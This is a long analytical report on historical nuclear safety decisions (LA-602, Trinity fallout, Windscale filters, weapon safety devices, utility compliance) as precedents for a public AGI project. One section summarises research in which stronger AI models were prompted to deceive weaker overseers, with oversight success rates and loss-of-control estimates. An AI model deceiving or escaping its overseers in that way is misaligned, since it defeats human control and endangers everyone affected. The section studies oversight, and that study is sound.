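The low safety factor of 1.6 applies to air more than 100,000 times hotter than the air around a real bomb, which Bethe (1946) put at roughly one million degrees in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nuclei carry positive charges that repel one another, and at a million degrees they almost never move fast enough to touch. Even in the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, carbon takes several million years to react with hydrogen. Bethe calculated that this was too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴.

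He also answered other scientists who had written to ask why stars keep burning if air cannot. A star is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to get out, which keeps its centre hot. A bomb heats only a small pocket of air or water, which quickly loses its heat to the cold material around it.

Reaching the dangerous temperatures would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to a passage of LA-602 in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, light passing through the hot gas would take energy from the electrons and carry it away, a process called Compton scattering.

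Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude the "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they considered further work "highly desirable".

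Oak Ridge National Laboratory did that work in the early 1950s, when it built an accelerator to measure how often such nuclei fuse. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the Trinity device, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

### Three in a million

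Many later accounts say that Compton set a limit on the risk he would accept. That limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed him. According to the passage that Inside Science reprints, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in one million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the project continued.

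The number has changed in retelling. Horgan gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, and calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe rejected Buck's figure altogether. In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin* as a warning about nuclear weapons. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had kept worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. If that is correct, Compton can hardly have compared their result with a limit of his own.

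LA-602 gives Bethe's objection some support, because it calculates a ratio of energy loss to energy gain and gives no probability of disaster. Under given conditions, nitrogen either sustains a reaction or it doesn't, so a probability could describe only how far someone trusted the calculation. Bethe's public statements became firmer over time. After his work on the bomb, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than "impossible".

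If Compton did set the limit, he was accepting a small risk on behalf of everyone alive, and nobody outside the project had agreed to it. The world population was about 2.3 billion in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

Buck's article also attributes to Compton the view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. On this view, a rival's victory is less bad than a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The hypothetical officials in *The Manhattan Trap*, who thought Chinese domination as bad as extinction, would have accepted more risk. But Buck published the remark fourteen years after Germany's defeat, and Compton never had to act on it, given the physicists' calculations.

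### What the precaution cost

The checking took up some of a few physicists' time, and there is no sign that it delayed the Trinity test. Even if ten physicists had worked on the question for a full year at a salary of $5,000 each, it would have cost $50,000, or about 0.003 percent of the $1.8 billion that, by Ord's account, the United States spent on the bomb in its last three years of development. The project did not have to accept a delay or a less capable weapon, the kinds of sacrifice that advocates expect a public AGI project to make more readily than a company would.

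The physicists also had a strong personal reason to check, because a burning atmosphere would have killed them and their families along with everyone else. They did not need to care about strangers to take the danger seriously, and the directors of a private company would have had the same reason. Fallout from the test endangered mainly other people, so the way the project handled it is better evidence of how much the leaders of a public project care about outsiders.

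The government could have taken more expensive precautions, such as measuring the reactions between nitrogen nuclei before the bomb test instead of several years after it. The accelerator it eventually built at Oak Ridge for these measurements also produced data that Teller wanted for the hydrogen bomb, so not all of its cost counts as safety spending. For security reasons, officials did not tell Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, why they wanted the results.

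Ord mainly objects to who did the checking. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb had a motive to conclude that the bomb was safe. He suggests the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, and a separate group of atomic scientists to study the problem from the beginning. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for humanity that the checking was good enough.

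Asking foreign scientists in 1942 might have helped Germany. The physicists best able to judge the calculation already worked on the bomb, so outsiders might not have found a mistake that those physicists had missed. Neither of Ord's suggestions required telling outsiders, but either would have taken more of the project's scientists' scarce time.

Outside scientists raised the subject after the war, when the US Navy planned to test atomic bombs at sea. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had not specialized in nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. Bethe's article in the *Bulletin* that March set out the physics and said that a detailed study would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb. This public explanation cost very little, but it came eight months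 after Trinity.

Germany's bomb programme offers a rough comparison. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control. According to Speer, Adolf Hitler was not pleased by the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but he also joked about it. Germany had largely given up on a bomb by 1942, mostly for practical reasons, so Speer's story is weak evidence of how much risk German leaders would have accepted.

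The American physicists deserve credit for taking Teller's question seriously. It reached Compton within weeks, good theorists worked on it, and their answer was correct. Ord thinks some scientific teams would have ignored the question. Once a sound calculation had shown that the air would not burn, a long postponement would have added little safety. The episode is good evidence that a national project under great pressure can investigate a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show whether the Manhattan Project would have stopped if the answer had been unclear.

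### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, scientists at Los Alamos made a serious mistake in another calculation, the expected yield of an early hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives 6 megatons, and press reports cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* gave a range of 4 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

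The bomb's main fuel was lithium, which comes in two forms. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do almost nothing, so they removed much of the lithium-7. According to Ord, the lithium-7 that remained contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The unexpectedly large explosion spread fallout over a wider area. Nielsen writes that it exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed.

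Ord uses the test to question how much anyone should have trusted the earlier result. The scientists had spent much longer on the hydrogen bomb calculation and knew more about fusion by then, yet they left out the most important reaction. He thinks people deciding whether to risk humanity's survival should demand less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in the calculation.

That standard may be too weak, because the chance that a calculation is wrong can be much larger than the calculated risk. Suppose a team calculates that the risk of ignition is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is 1 percent. The overall risk is then about ten in a million, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

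A second team could reduce this risk considerably. If it also had a one in 1,000 chance of missing the flaw, and the two teams' mistakes were independent, the chance that both missed it would be one in a million. The overall risk would fall to about one in 90 million. In practice the teams would probably have read the same textbooks and shared some assumptions (two teams at Los Alamos might both have ignored lithium-7, for example), so the improvement would be smaller.

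Castle Bravo is only partly comparable to LA-602. The bomb's designers were trying to predict what would happen and could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for the worst that could happen. An unknown reaction between nitrogen nuclei would have made little difference to their conclusion, because they had already assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they touched. A threefold error would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6, but only at temperatures far beyond the reach of any bomb. Castle Bravo is therefore a better argument against trusting an expert's best estimate than against trusting a calculation with such pessimistic assumptions. But it also shows why the three physicists were right to worry about a process they had not thought of.

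### A precedent for AI

Some writers on AI now treat the ignition calculation as an example to follow. Nielsen opens a talk on the risks of superintelligence with Castle Bravo. Ord wrote his history partly for people developing AI. He warns against using it as a map, though, because AI is not only a weapon and may be developed by companies rather than governments at war.

The physicist Max Tegmark has made the most specific proposal. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he wants companies building superintelligence to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. His own estimate is about 90 percent, 300,000 times Buck's figure. He hopes that results from several companies using an agreed method would create political pressure for safety.

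*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which defines the term, tries to show how such a calculation could begin. Its experiments are games in which a weaker AI model oversees a stronger one that tries to deceive or outwit it. The paper measures the difference in their general ability on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. At that gap, the estimated success rate of oversight ranged from 9.4 percent in one game to 51.7 percent in another. Even the higher figure is close to chance, since a judge choosing at random would succeed half the time in that game.

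The researchers acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight, and they merely prompted the models to behave deceptively. The physicists had a firmer basis for their calculation because nuclei cannot react more often than they collide, which let them safely overstate the danger. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how well a superintelligent system could deceive the people checking it, so an AI developer cannot simply assume the worst case and show that it is harmless.

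An AI developer may also face the danger repeatedly. If each new generation of systems carries a probability p of permanent loss of control, the paper calculates the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half as

t½ = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p),

where τ is the time between generations. With one generation a year and a 1 percent risk each time, this takes 69 years. With a 10 percent risk, it takes less than seven. A limit that might seem tolerable for a single test, such as Trinity, would therefore be too loose for a project that planned to keep building more capable systems.

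Whatever limit Compton had in mind, his physicists agreed on the answer, whereas AI experts do not. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* contrasts the views of two pioneers of modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of losing control high enough to make it the default outcome, while Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible. Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 percent. The leaders of a national AGI project who wanted to go ahead could find a respected expert to tell them it was safe, and they would have to decide whether to wait while the experts still disagreed.

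## When safety cost time, money or secrecy, what did the atomic bomb projects choose?

The Manhattan Project gave up almost nothing to check whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Other precautions would have forced its leaders, and the leaders of later British and American weapons programmes, to give up time, money, secrecy or weapon performance. Their decisions about those precautions are better evidence of how much a public AGI project would sacrifice for safety.

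### Extra fuel channels and remote sites

DuPont, a chemical company, designed and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for the bomb. The government covered its costs and paid it a fee of one dollar, so extra caution did not reduce its profit.

An early design for the Hanford reactor had 1,500 fuel channels. In a recollection published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a DuPont engineer describes warning the company's manufacturing director that it would probably fall short of its planned 250 megawatts. The engineer and a colleague proposed using more uranium in each channel and increasing the number of channels to 2,004. DuPont had to act at once because the shielding blocks were about to leave for Hanford, but the engineer considered the lost time "acceptable". Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits the extra capacity to another DuPont engineer,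 Worthington, who required a third more because that was normal practice in chemical engineering. Some scientists complained that the company was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Soon after the first reactor started up in September 1944, it began to shut itself down. The chain reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep a reactor running. The operators fixed this by loading the spare channels with fuel, and the power became steady once about 1,950 channels were loaded. With only 1,500 channels, the reactor would have been useless.

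The best-known example of caution in the Manhattan Project therefore came from a private company. It is weak evidence about safety, though, because the main danger was that the reactor would not work, and anyone who wanted plutonium had a reason to pay for the extra channels.

The Manhattan Project accepted more risk when caution would have meant a long delay. The Hanford reactor was over a million times as powerful as the first experimental reactor in Chicago. It was also water-cooled, whereas the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was air-cooled. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* explains that there was no time to build another pilot plant or test the new engineering rigorously. The engineers did include a backup in case the power failed. The weight of a pile of rocks kept hydraulic oil under pressure, ready to push the control rods into the reactor and stop it, according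 to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Exploring the Reactor*.

The project also spent money to build in an isolated place. In December 1942, an army colonel and two DuPont engineers inspected six possible sites in Washington, Oregon and California. They chose Hanford, which covered about 780 square miles. The Atomic Heritage Foundation lists isolation among the site's attractions, along with a long construction season and plenty of water and hydroelectric power. The government had to buy the land and evict the people who lived there.

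Hanford's isolation protected outsiders from an accident and helped keep the work secret, so the choice of site doesn't show what the project's leaders would do if safety and secrecy conflicted.

### The official accident record

The Manhattan District (1945), the army organization that ran most of the Manhattan Project, reported workplace injury rates 62 percent below those of private industry, over about 548 million hours of work between January 1943 and June 1945. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project* counts 62 deaths at Hanford and Oak Ridge in those years, 54 of them in construction, and 3,879 disabling injuries.

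Most of these safety measures paid for themselves. The District estimated that its safety programme cost $2.8 million, or about a dollar a month for each employee, and saved 94 lives and 814,000 days of work. That is about $3.44 for each day saved, less than a construction worker earned in a day. In one plant, workers had been vacuuming dust from high beams without safety lines. Once they had belts and lines, they worked so much faster that the contractor needed only half as many people.

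The District's advantage was also much larger in construction than in the work that was specific to the bomb.

| Disabling injuries per million hours worked, 1944 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Manhattan District, construction | 6.5 |
| Private construction firms reporting to the Department of Labor | 27.7 |
| Manhattan District, operation of plants and laboratories | 8.1 |
| Chemical companies in the National Safety Council | 10.2 |
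| Army Ordnance Department plants | 6.5 |

The District's plant operations had an injury rate about 21 percent below that of the chemical industry, the closest private comparison. The rate was about a quarter higher than at the Ordnance Department's plants, though the Ordnance plants had more deaths per hour worked. After the war, the atomic programme still had a lower injury rate than the chemical industry. Physics Today's *AEC's Safety Record* (1952) reports that contractors operating the programme's plants had 2.65 injuries per million hours in 1951, compared with 5.82 for the chemical industry in 1950.

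The wartime figures leave out Los Alamos, where 24 people died between 1943 and September 1946, including the physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who died from the radiation of accidental chain reactions. The figures also exclude suppliers that worked for a fixed price. An injury counted only if it killed or permanently disabled a worker, or kept the worker off the job on a later day. The figures would not have included a cancer that appeared 20 years later.

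Secrecy also weakened the usual checks on employers. The District generally kept out state labour inspectors and insurers' representatives, and it could not share safety information widely among its sites. Its own staff did the inspections, investigated fatal accidents and compiled the statistics.

### Fallout from the Trinity test

The accident record doesn't cover the people who lived near the Trinity test site in New Mexico. They were at risk from fallout, the radioactive dust that an atomic explosion throws up and the wind carries away.

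General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, made the final choice of test site. The scientists wanted it far from towns but close enough to Los Alamos to limit travel. According to CDC's *The Trinity Test*, the chosen area was at least 12 miles from the nearest homes to the north and west, and 27 to 30 miles from the nearest towns. Some of Groves's other criteria had nothing to do with safety. He wanted no American Indians on the land so that he could avoid dealing with the interior secretary, and he gave up a site in California because he would have had to ask General George Patton for it. Nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles of the explosion, according to *Collateral damage* (2023).

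Before the test, the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. The National Security Archive (2024) concludes that safety was not one of Groves's top priorities. He cared most about secrecy, but he also wanted to avoid legal trouble, so he agreed to a monitoring system and an evacuation plan. Soldiers waited with tents, food and vehicles for several hundred people. Officials had also written a press release that would blame any evacuation on gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

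Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved an evacuation threshold of 60 to 100 roentgen of radiation exposure. Residents could therefore receive 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit of 0.1 roentgen before the army moved them. The monitors checked only for radiation from outside the body, not for dust that people might breathe in or swallow.

The project's leaders neither warned residents before the test nor moved them. Moving the nearest families would have cost little money, since the soldiers and vehicles were already there. The main drawback would have been a greater risk of exposing the secret. The evacuation might also have taken time, and President Truman wanted a result for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam.

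On the morning of 16 July 1945, the radiation monitor Arthur Breslow found the count rising so quickly that he considered an immediate evacuation but decided against it. A few days later Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long.

The planners had overlooked some of the people living there. At one ranch house, probably the Ratliff family's, scientists calculated that the radiation had initially reached 7 roentgen an hour, enough for a person outdoors to exceed the daily limit in less than a minute. Medical staff quietly visited the Ratliffs over the following months and judged them healthy. *Fallout from the Trinity nuclear test* recounts that Groves decided the site was too small for another test of that size and proposed that future sites have no inhabitants for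 at least 150 miles.

Researchers took decades to estimate the harm from the Trinity test. A 2010 study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public areas had reached 10,000 times the level allowed today, but it could not determine how many people were harmed. The National Cancer Institute later used reconstructed doses to estimate that the fallout caused about 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers and 0.3 percent of all cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population, since nobody can tell which individual cancers the test caused. In 1990 Congress created a compensation programme for people exposed to fallout, but did not extend it to the people downwind of Trinity until 2025.

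Groves had a serious reason to value speed and secrecy, because thousands of people were dying every week in the war with Japan and he hoped the bomb would end it. But the press release shows that officials had already thought of a way to evacuate people without telling them about the bomb. An evacuation beforehand might still have attracted attention, but so did the explosion, which was visible up to 160 miles away, according to the National Park Service.

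### Telling the workers at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, where factories separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, secrecy endangered workers and plants. Under a policy called compartmentalization, the project gave each worker only the information needed for their task.

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described a safety problem at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, visited the plant and saw workers moving a uranium solution in a large container. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. The army's officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and believed that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them much better at splitting uranium, so a far smaller amount in solution could start a chain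 reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

Physicists at Los Alamos calculated how much material the plant could safely keep together, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman insisted that the staff understand how a chain reaction worked, because a list of rules would not cover every situation. If the army refused, he was to reply that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

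Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events from 30 years earlier, so the details may not be exact. Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, acknowledged in its own history (2014) that workers did not always get the detailed information they needed to handle materials safely.

This is one of the clearest cases of the project's leaders giving up some secrecy for safety. They gave up only a little, because the staff learned about chain reactions under the same secrecy rules as before. They also had much to gain, because an accident would have interrupted production of the uranium they needed. The residents around Trinity mattered much less to the project, and no laboratory threatened to disclaim responsibility for their safety.

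### Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. Fans cooled each reactor by blowing air through it and up a chimney about 400 feet high.

In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what would happen if a fire sent radioactive material up a chimney. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, dismissed the idea of filters. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he told Price not to be "so silly", because two tons of air went up the chimney every second. Price's concerns reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, who returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the reactors needed filters.

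By then, work on the chimneys was well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top. The government had told the engineers to make Britain a nuclear power by 1952, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The engineers called the filters "Cockcroft's Follies" and considered them an expensive and pointless delay.

On 8 October 1957, operators heated one of the reactors to release energy that neutrons had stored in its graphite, as they had done seven times before. An official inquiry led by William Penney, who had directed the design of Britain's bomb, found that the operators had applied a second round of heating too soon and too quickly. The fuel caught fire and burned for two days. The staff tried carbon dioxide and then water, and the fire went out when they switched off the fans feeding it air.

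The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Windscale from nuclear pioneer to decommissioning landmark* estimates that the filters trapped about 95 percent of the radioactive dust. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* puts the figure at roughly 90 percent. If these estimates are right, 10 to 20 times as much dust would have escaped without the filters. Radioactive iodine still contaminated the area, and officials stopped distributing milk from 17 farms. The atomic energy authority paid farmers £60,000 for milk they had to throw away.

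Cockcroft's filters are the best evidence here that a public project may pay to protect outsiders. They were expensive, threatened a politically important deadline and did not increase plutonium output. But the project accepted them only because a powerful scientist took up a junior colleague's warning, and the chimneys would have had no filters if Owen had made the decision alone.

The filters also didn't slow production once the reactors were running. Safer operation would have, and the government wanted the plutonium quickly. By the mid-1950s it also wanted tritium for a hydrogen bomb, both to keep up with the superpowers and to win American cooperation. The operators put lithium-magnesium cartridges into the reactors to make the tritium, and Penney could not rule out that one of these cartridges had started the fire.

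The reactors had too few instruments to monitor the release of stored energy, a problem their designers had not known about. David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist, found that the person in charge of the operation had fewer than a hundred words of written guidance. The safety officers' responsibilities were also unclear. Lorna Arnold, the atomic energy authority's official historian, concluded that an accident had become "inevitable" and that the government had been too quick to blame the operators.

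The authority wanted to publish Penney's report, but the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept it secret because he feared publication would damage public confidence and a new nuclear agreement with the United States. The government published a summary that attributed the fire partly to staff errors. However, the fire led to a new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to license and regulate nuclear sites.

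### Safety devices on nuclear weapons

For decades, the American government had to decide how much to spend on preventing its nuclear weapons from going off by accident. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of the steps needed to detonate, and a Sandia engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

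The Sandia laboratory did much of the weapons' electrical design. In 1968 the Pentagon adopted a standard that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident should be less than one in a million. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that American nuclear researchers had by then devised the first frameworks for analysing such risks, so the programme did not lack methods.

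Sandia's engineers developed a system that isolated the critical electrical parts behind "strong links", switches designed to let power through only in response to signals that an accident was very unlikely to produce. The system also contained "weak links", parts that would fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. The system entered service in 1977.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, wrote to the government's nuclear weapons officials urging them to modify or retire the least safe of the older weapons. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), military leaders resisted Sandia's engineers because they did not want to spend money on weapons that would soon be obsolete, take them out of service for modification, or add parts that might stop them working in a war. For another 15 years, some of the weapons that worried Fowler stayed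 on bombers ready for immediate take-off.

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the stockpile. They found that only about half of American weapons had the modern electrical system and only about a quarter had an insensitive explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire and scatter plutonium. In June 1990, after the danger became public, the defence secretary took the short-range missiles that most concerned the experts off bombers on alert.

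The insensitive explosive also releases only about two-thirds as much energy for its weight as the conventional kind, so a warhead needs more of it. The Navy chose the conventional explosive for a new warhead on its Trident II missile because heavier warheads would have reduced the missile's range or how many it could carry. Drell's panel recommended reconsidering that choice.

Everyone in this dispute had evidence that accidents happened, and the country could afford safety changes, since it was spending heavily on new weapons at the same time. The officers who would have had to give up some readiness thought a weapon that failed in war was a greater danger than an accident. Engineers inside the programme kept pressing for change, but the decisive pressure came when Congress and the public became involved.

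### When the leaders paid

| Precaution | Whom or what it protected | Main cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra channels at Hanford | Plutonium production | Money and a short delay | Accepted |
| Explaining chain reactions at Oak Ridge | Workers and the plant | Some secrecy | Accepted after Los Alamos insisted |
| Warning or moving Trinity's neighbours | Residents | Secrecy and possibly time | Refused |
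| Filters at Windscale | Mainly residents | Money and delay | Accepted after Cockcroft insisted |
| Safer devices on older weapons | Crews and civilians | Money, readiness and performance | Delayed for years |

The projects paid most readily for precautions that protected their own output. Cost alone doesn't explain the decisions, because the expensive Windscale filters were installed, while the Ratliffs weren't given a warning that would have cost little. Where outsiders had the most to lose, precautions depended on someone having enough authority to overrule the people responsible for the schedule, as Cockcroft did but Hirschfelder did not.

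The atomic bomb projects were also more willing to spend money on safety than to give up secrecy or military readiness for it. A national AGI project might therefore fund its safety staff generously and still refuse to publish a warning or to keep a militarily useful system out of service.

Five well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, because historians remember dramatic failures and narrow escapes better than routine caution, and there was no private atomic bomb project to compare with these. A private company might have treated Trinity's neighbours just as badly, but it would have found it harder to keep the explosion secret, and it would have had a stronger fear of the lawsuits that prompted Groves's evacuation plan. DuPont's behaviour shows that a company can be more cautious than the government scientists it works with, at least when the government pays.

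### Whether the comparison misleads

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that US energy secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". One important difference, she argues, is that a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misused a model that a company had released.

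Because of that difference, some of the lessons of these cases don't apply to AI. Distance protected people from an accident at Hanford, but putting a data centre in the desert doesn't protect them from a model that anyone can use over the internet. A filter can catch radioactive dust after a fire, but a developer cannot recover a stolen model once thieves have spread copies of it. The lessons about budgets, deadlines and secrecy are more applicable because they concern how officials treat people outside a project, so they can apply even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb.

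A national project could also reduce the misuse that Gibbons describes by keeping a dangerous system to itself, as the bomb projects did, whereas a company has to release its models to earn money. But this would not help if a system escaped control inside the project, where outsiders would have less chance of learning about the danger.

Gibbons accepts the nuclear comparison on individual power. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and she sees a similar danger in letting Sam Altman or Dario Amodei decide whether to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Nationalization would not necessarily solve that problem. Groves and Oppenheimer made decisions for everyone living near Trinity, who had no way to object.

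Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that people reach for historical analogies partly because they find the endings reassuring. The world survived the nuclear arms race, and no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. The delay in fitting safety devices therefore looks harmless in hindsight, but the officials who allowed it could not have known how it would end, and at Goldsboro whether a bomb exploded depended on one switch.

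## Do other public and multinational bodies pay more for safety than private firms?

Governments and companies both run power plants, hospitals and water utilities under the same safety laws, so these allow a fairer comparison of public and private owners than the atomic bomb projects do.

### Public and private owners under the same law

The US Clean Air Act limits air pollution, and the Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water and requires regular testing. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examined how well different owners obeyed these laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

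Konisky and Teodoro used regression, a statistical method, to compare publicly and privately owned facilities while holding constant the state, the year, and each facility's size, earlier violations, and surrounding poverty and unemployment. Publicly owned facilities did worse on all four measures.

| Violation | How much more common at public facilities |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% |
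| Serious breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% |
| Unsafe tap water or inadequate treatment | 14% |
| Failure to test water properly or report the results | 29% |

The differences in air pollution are small in absolute terms. In a given year, about 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke the rules in some way, and about 5 percent committed serious violations. Public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each figure.

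The table understates the difference between public and private water utilities because Konisky and Teodoro divided the gap in one typical state, Colorado, by the average number of violations across all utilities. Their regression implies that a public utility commits about 60 percent more health violations than an otherwise identical private one, and about 70 percent more testing and reporting violations. The testing failures are better evidence about owners because a missed test is usually the staff's fault, whereas a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

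Konisky and Teodoro think that public managers find it harder than companies do to pay for following the rules. A company can usually pass the expense on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians or voters to provide the money. Public managers also face weaker penalties for breaking the rules, because a regulator that fines a city takes money from the residents it is trying to protect, and it can hardly close the only water utility in town.

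Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air pollution rules were about 20 percent less likely to be fined than private ones. For water utilities, the gap in formal action was only 3 percent and was not statistically significant.

A public body may also have enough political support to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, fought in court to keep the Endangered Species Act from blocking its Tellico Dam. It lost, but Congress then exempted the dam from the act.

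This evidence has weaknesses. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of water utilities, published in 2008, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results contain several public-private differences like the ones they found. Governments may also run the facilities that no company wants, which would make public managers look worse than they are.

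Davies and Probst had earlier found in *Regulating Government* that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate a third law, the Clean Water Act. They also described the US Energy Department's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problem. Those sites resemble a national AGI project more than a town's waterworks does, because the government ran them for national security.

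A national AGI project could probably pay for safety more easily than a town, since Congress could give it tens of billions of dollars. Enforcing the rules could be harder, because a regulator would have to punish or stop one of the government's most important projects. Konisky has said privatization could be one solution to the problem he and Teodoro found, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He also suggests giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

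### Nuclear plants that entered a competitive market

American nuclear power provides a test of whether commercial pressure makes owners less careful. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based largely on their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity in a competitive market, and some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

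Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry. For example, if malfunctions fell from 10 to 6 a year at sold plants and from 10 to 7 at similar unsold ones, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer malfunction a year, because the other three would probably have disappeared anyway.

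Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The plants had fewer fires and fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power. Regulators took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. The plants also generated more electricity, so the new owners had not made them safer by running them less.

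In a summary of her work, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because they lost money whenever a reactor stopped. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each idle day costs its owner $480,000. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that a regulated utility earned its profit on the capital it had invested, so its profit depended less on how well it ran its plants.

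Lei and Tsai (2019) later disputed the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no statistically significant effect if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither analysis found that competition made the reactors less safe.

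The sales are weak evidence about public ownership, because most of the sellers were also private companies. They are better evidence about competition, but only about its effect on the kind of safety that keeps a plant running. Hausman could not measure the risk of a major accident, and an owner has less reason to prevent one because the owner's losses are limited.

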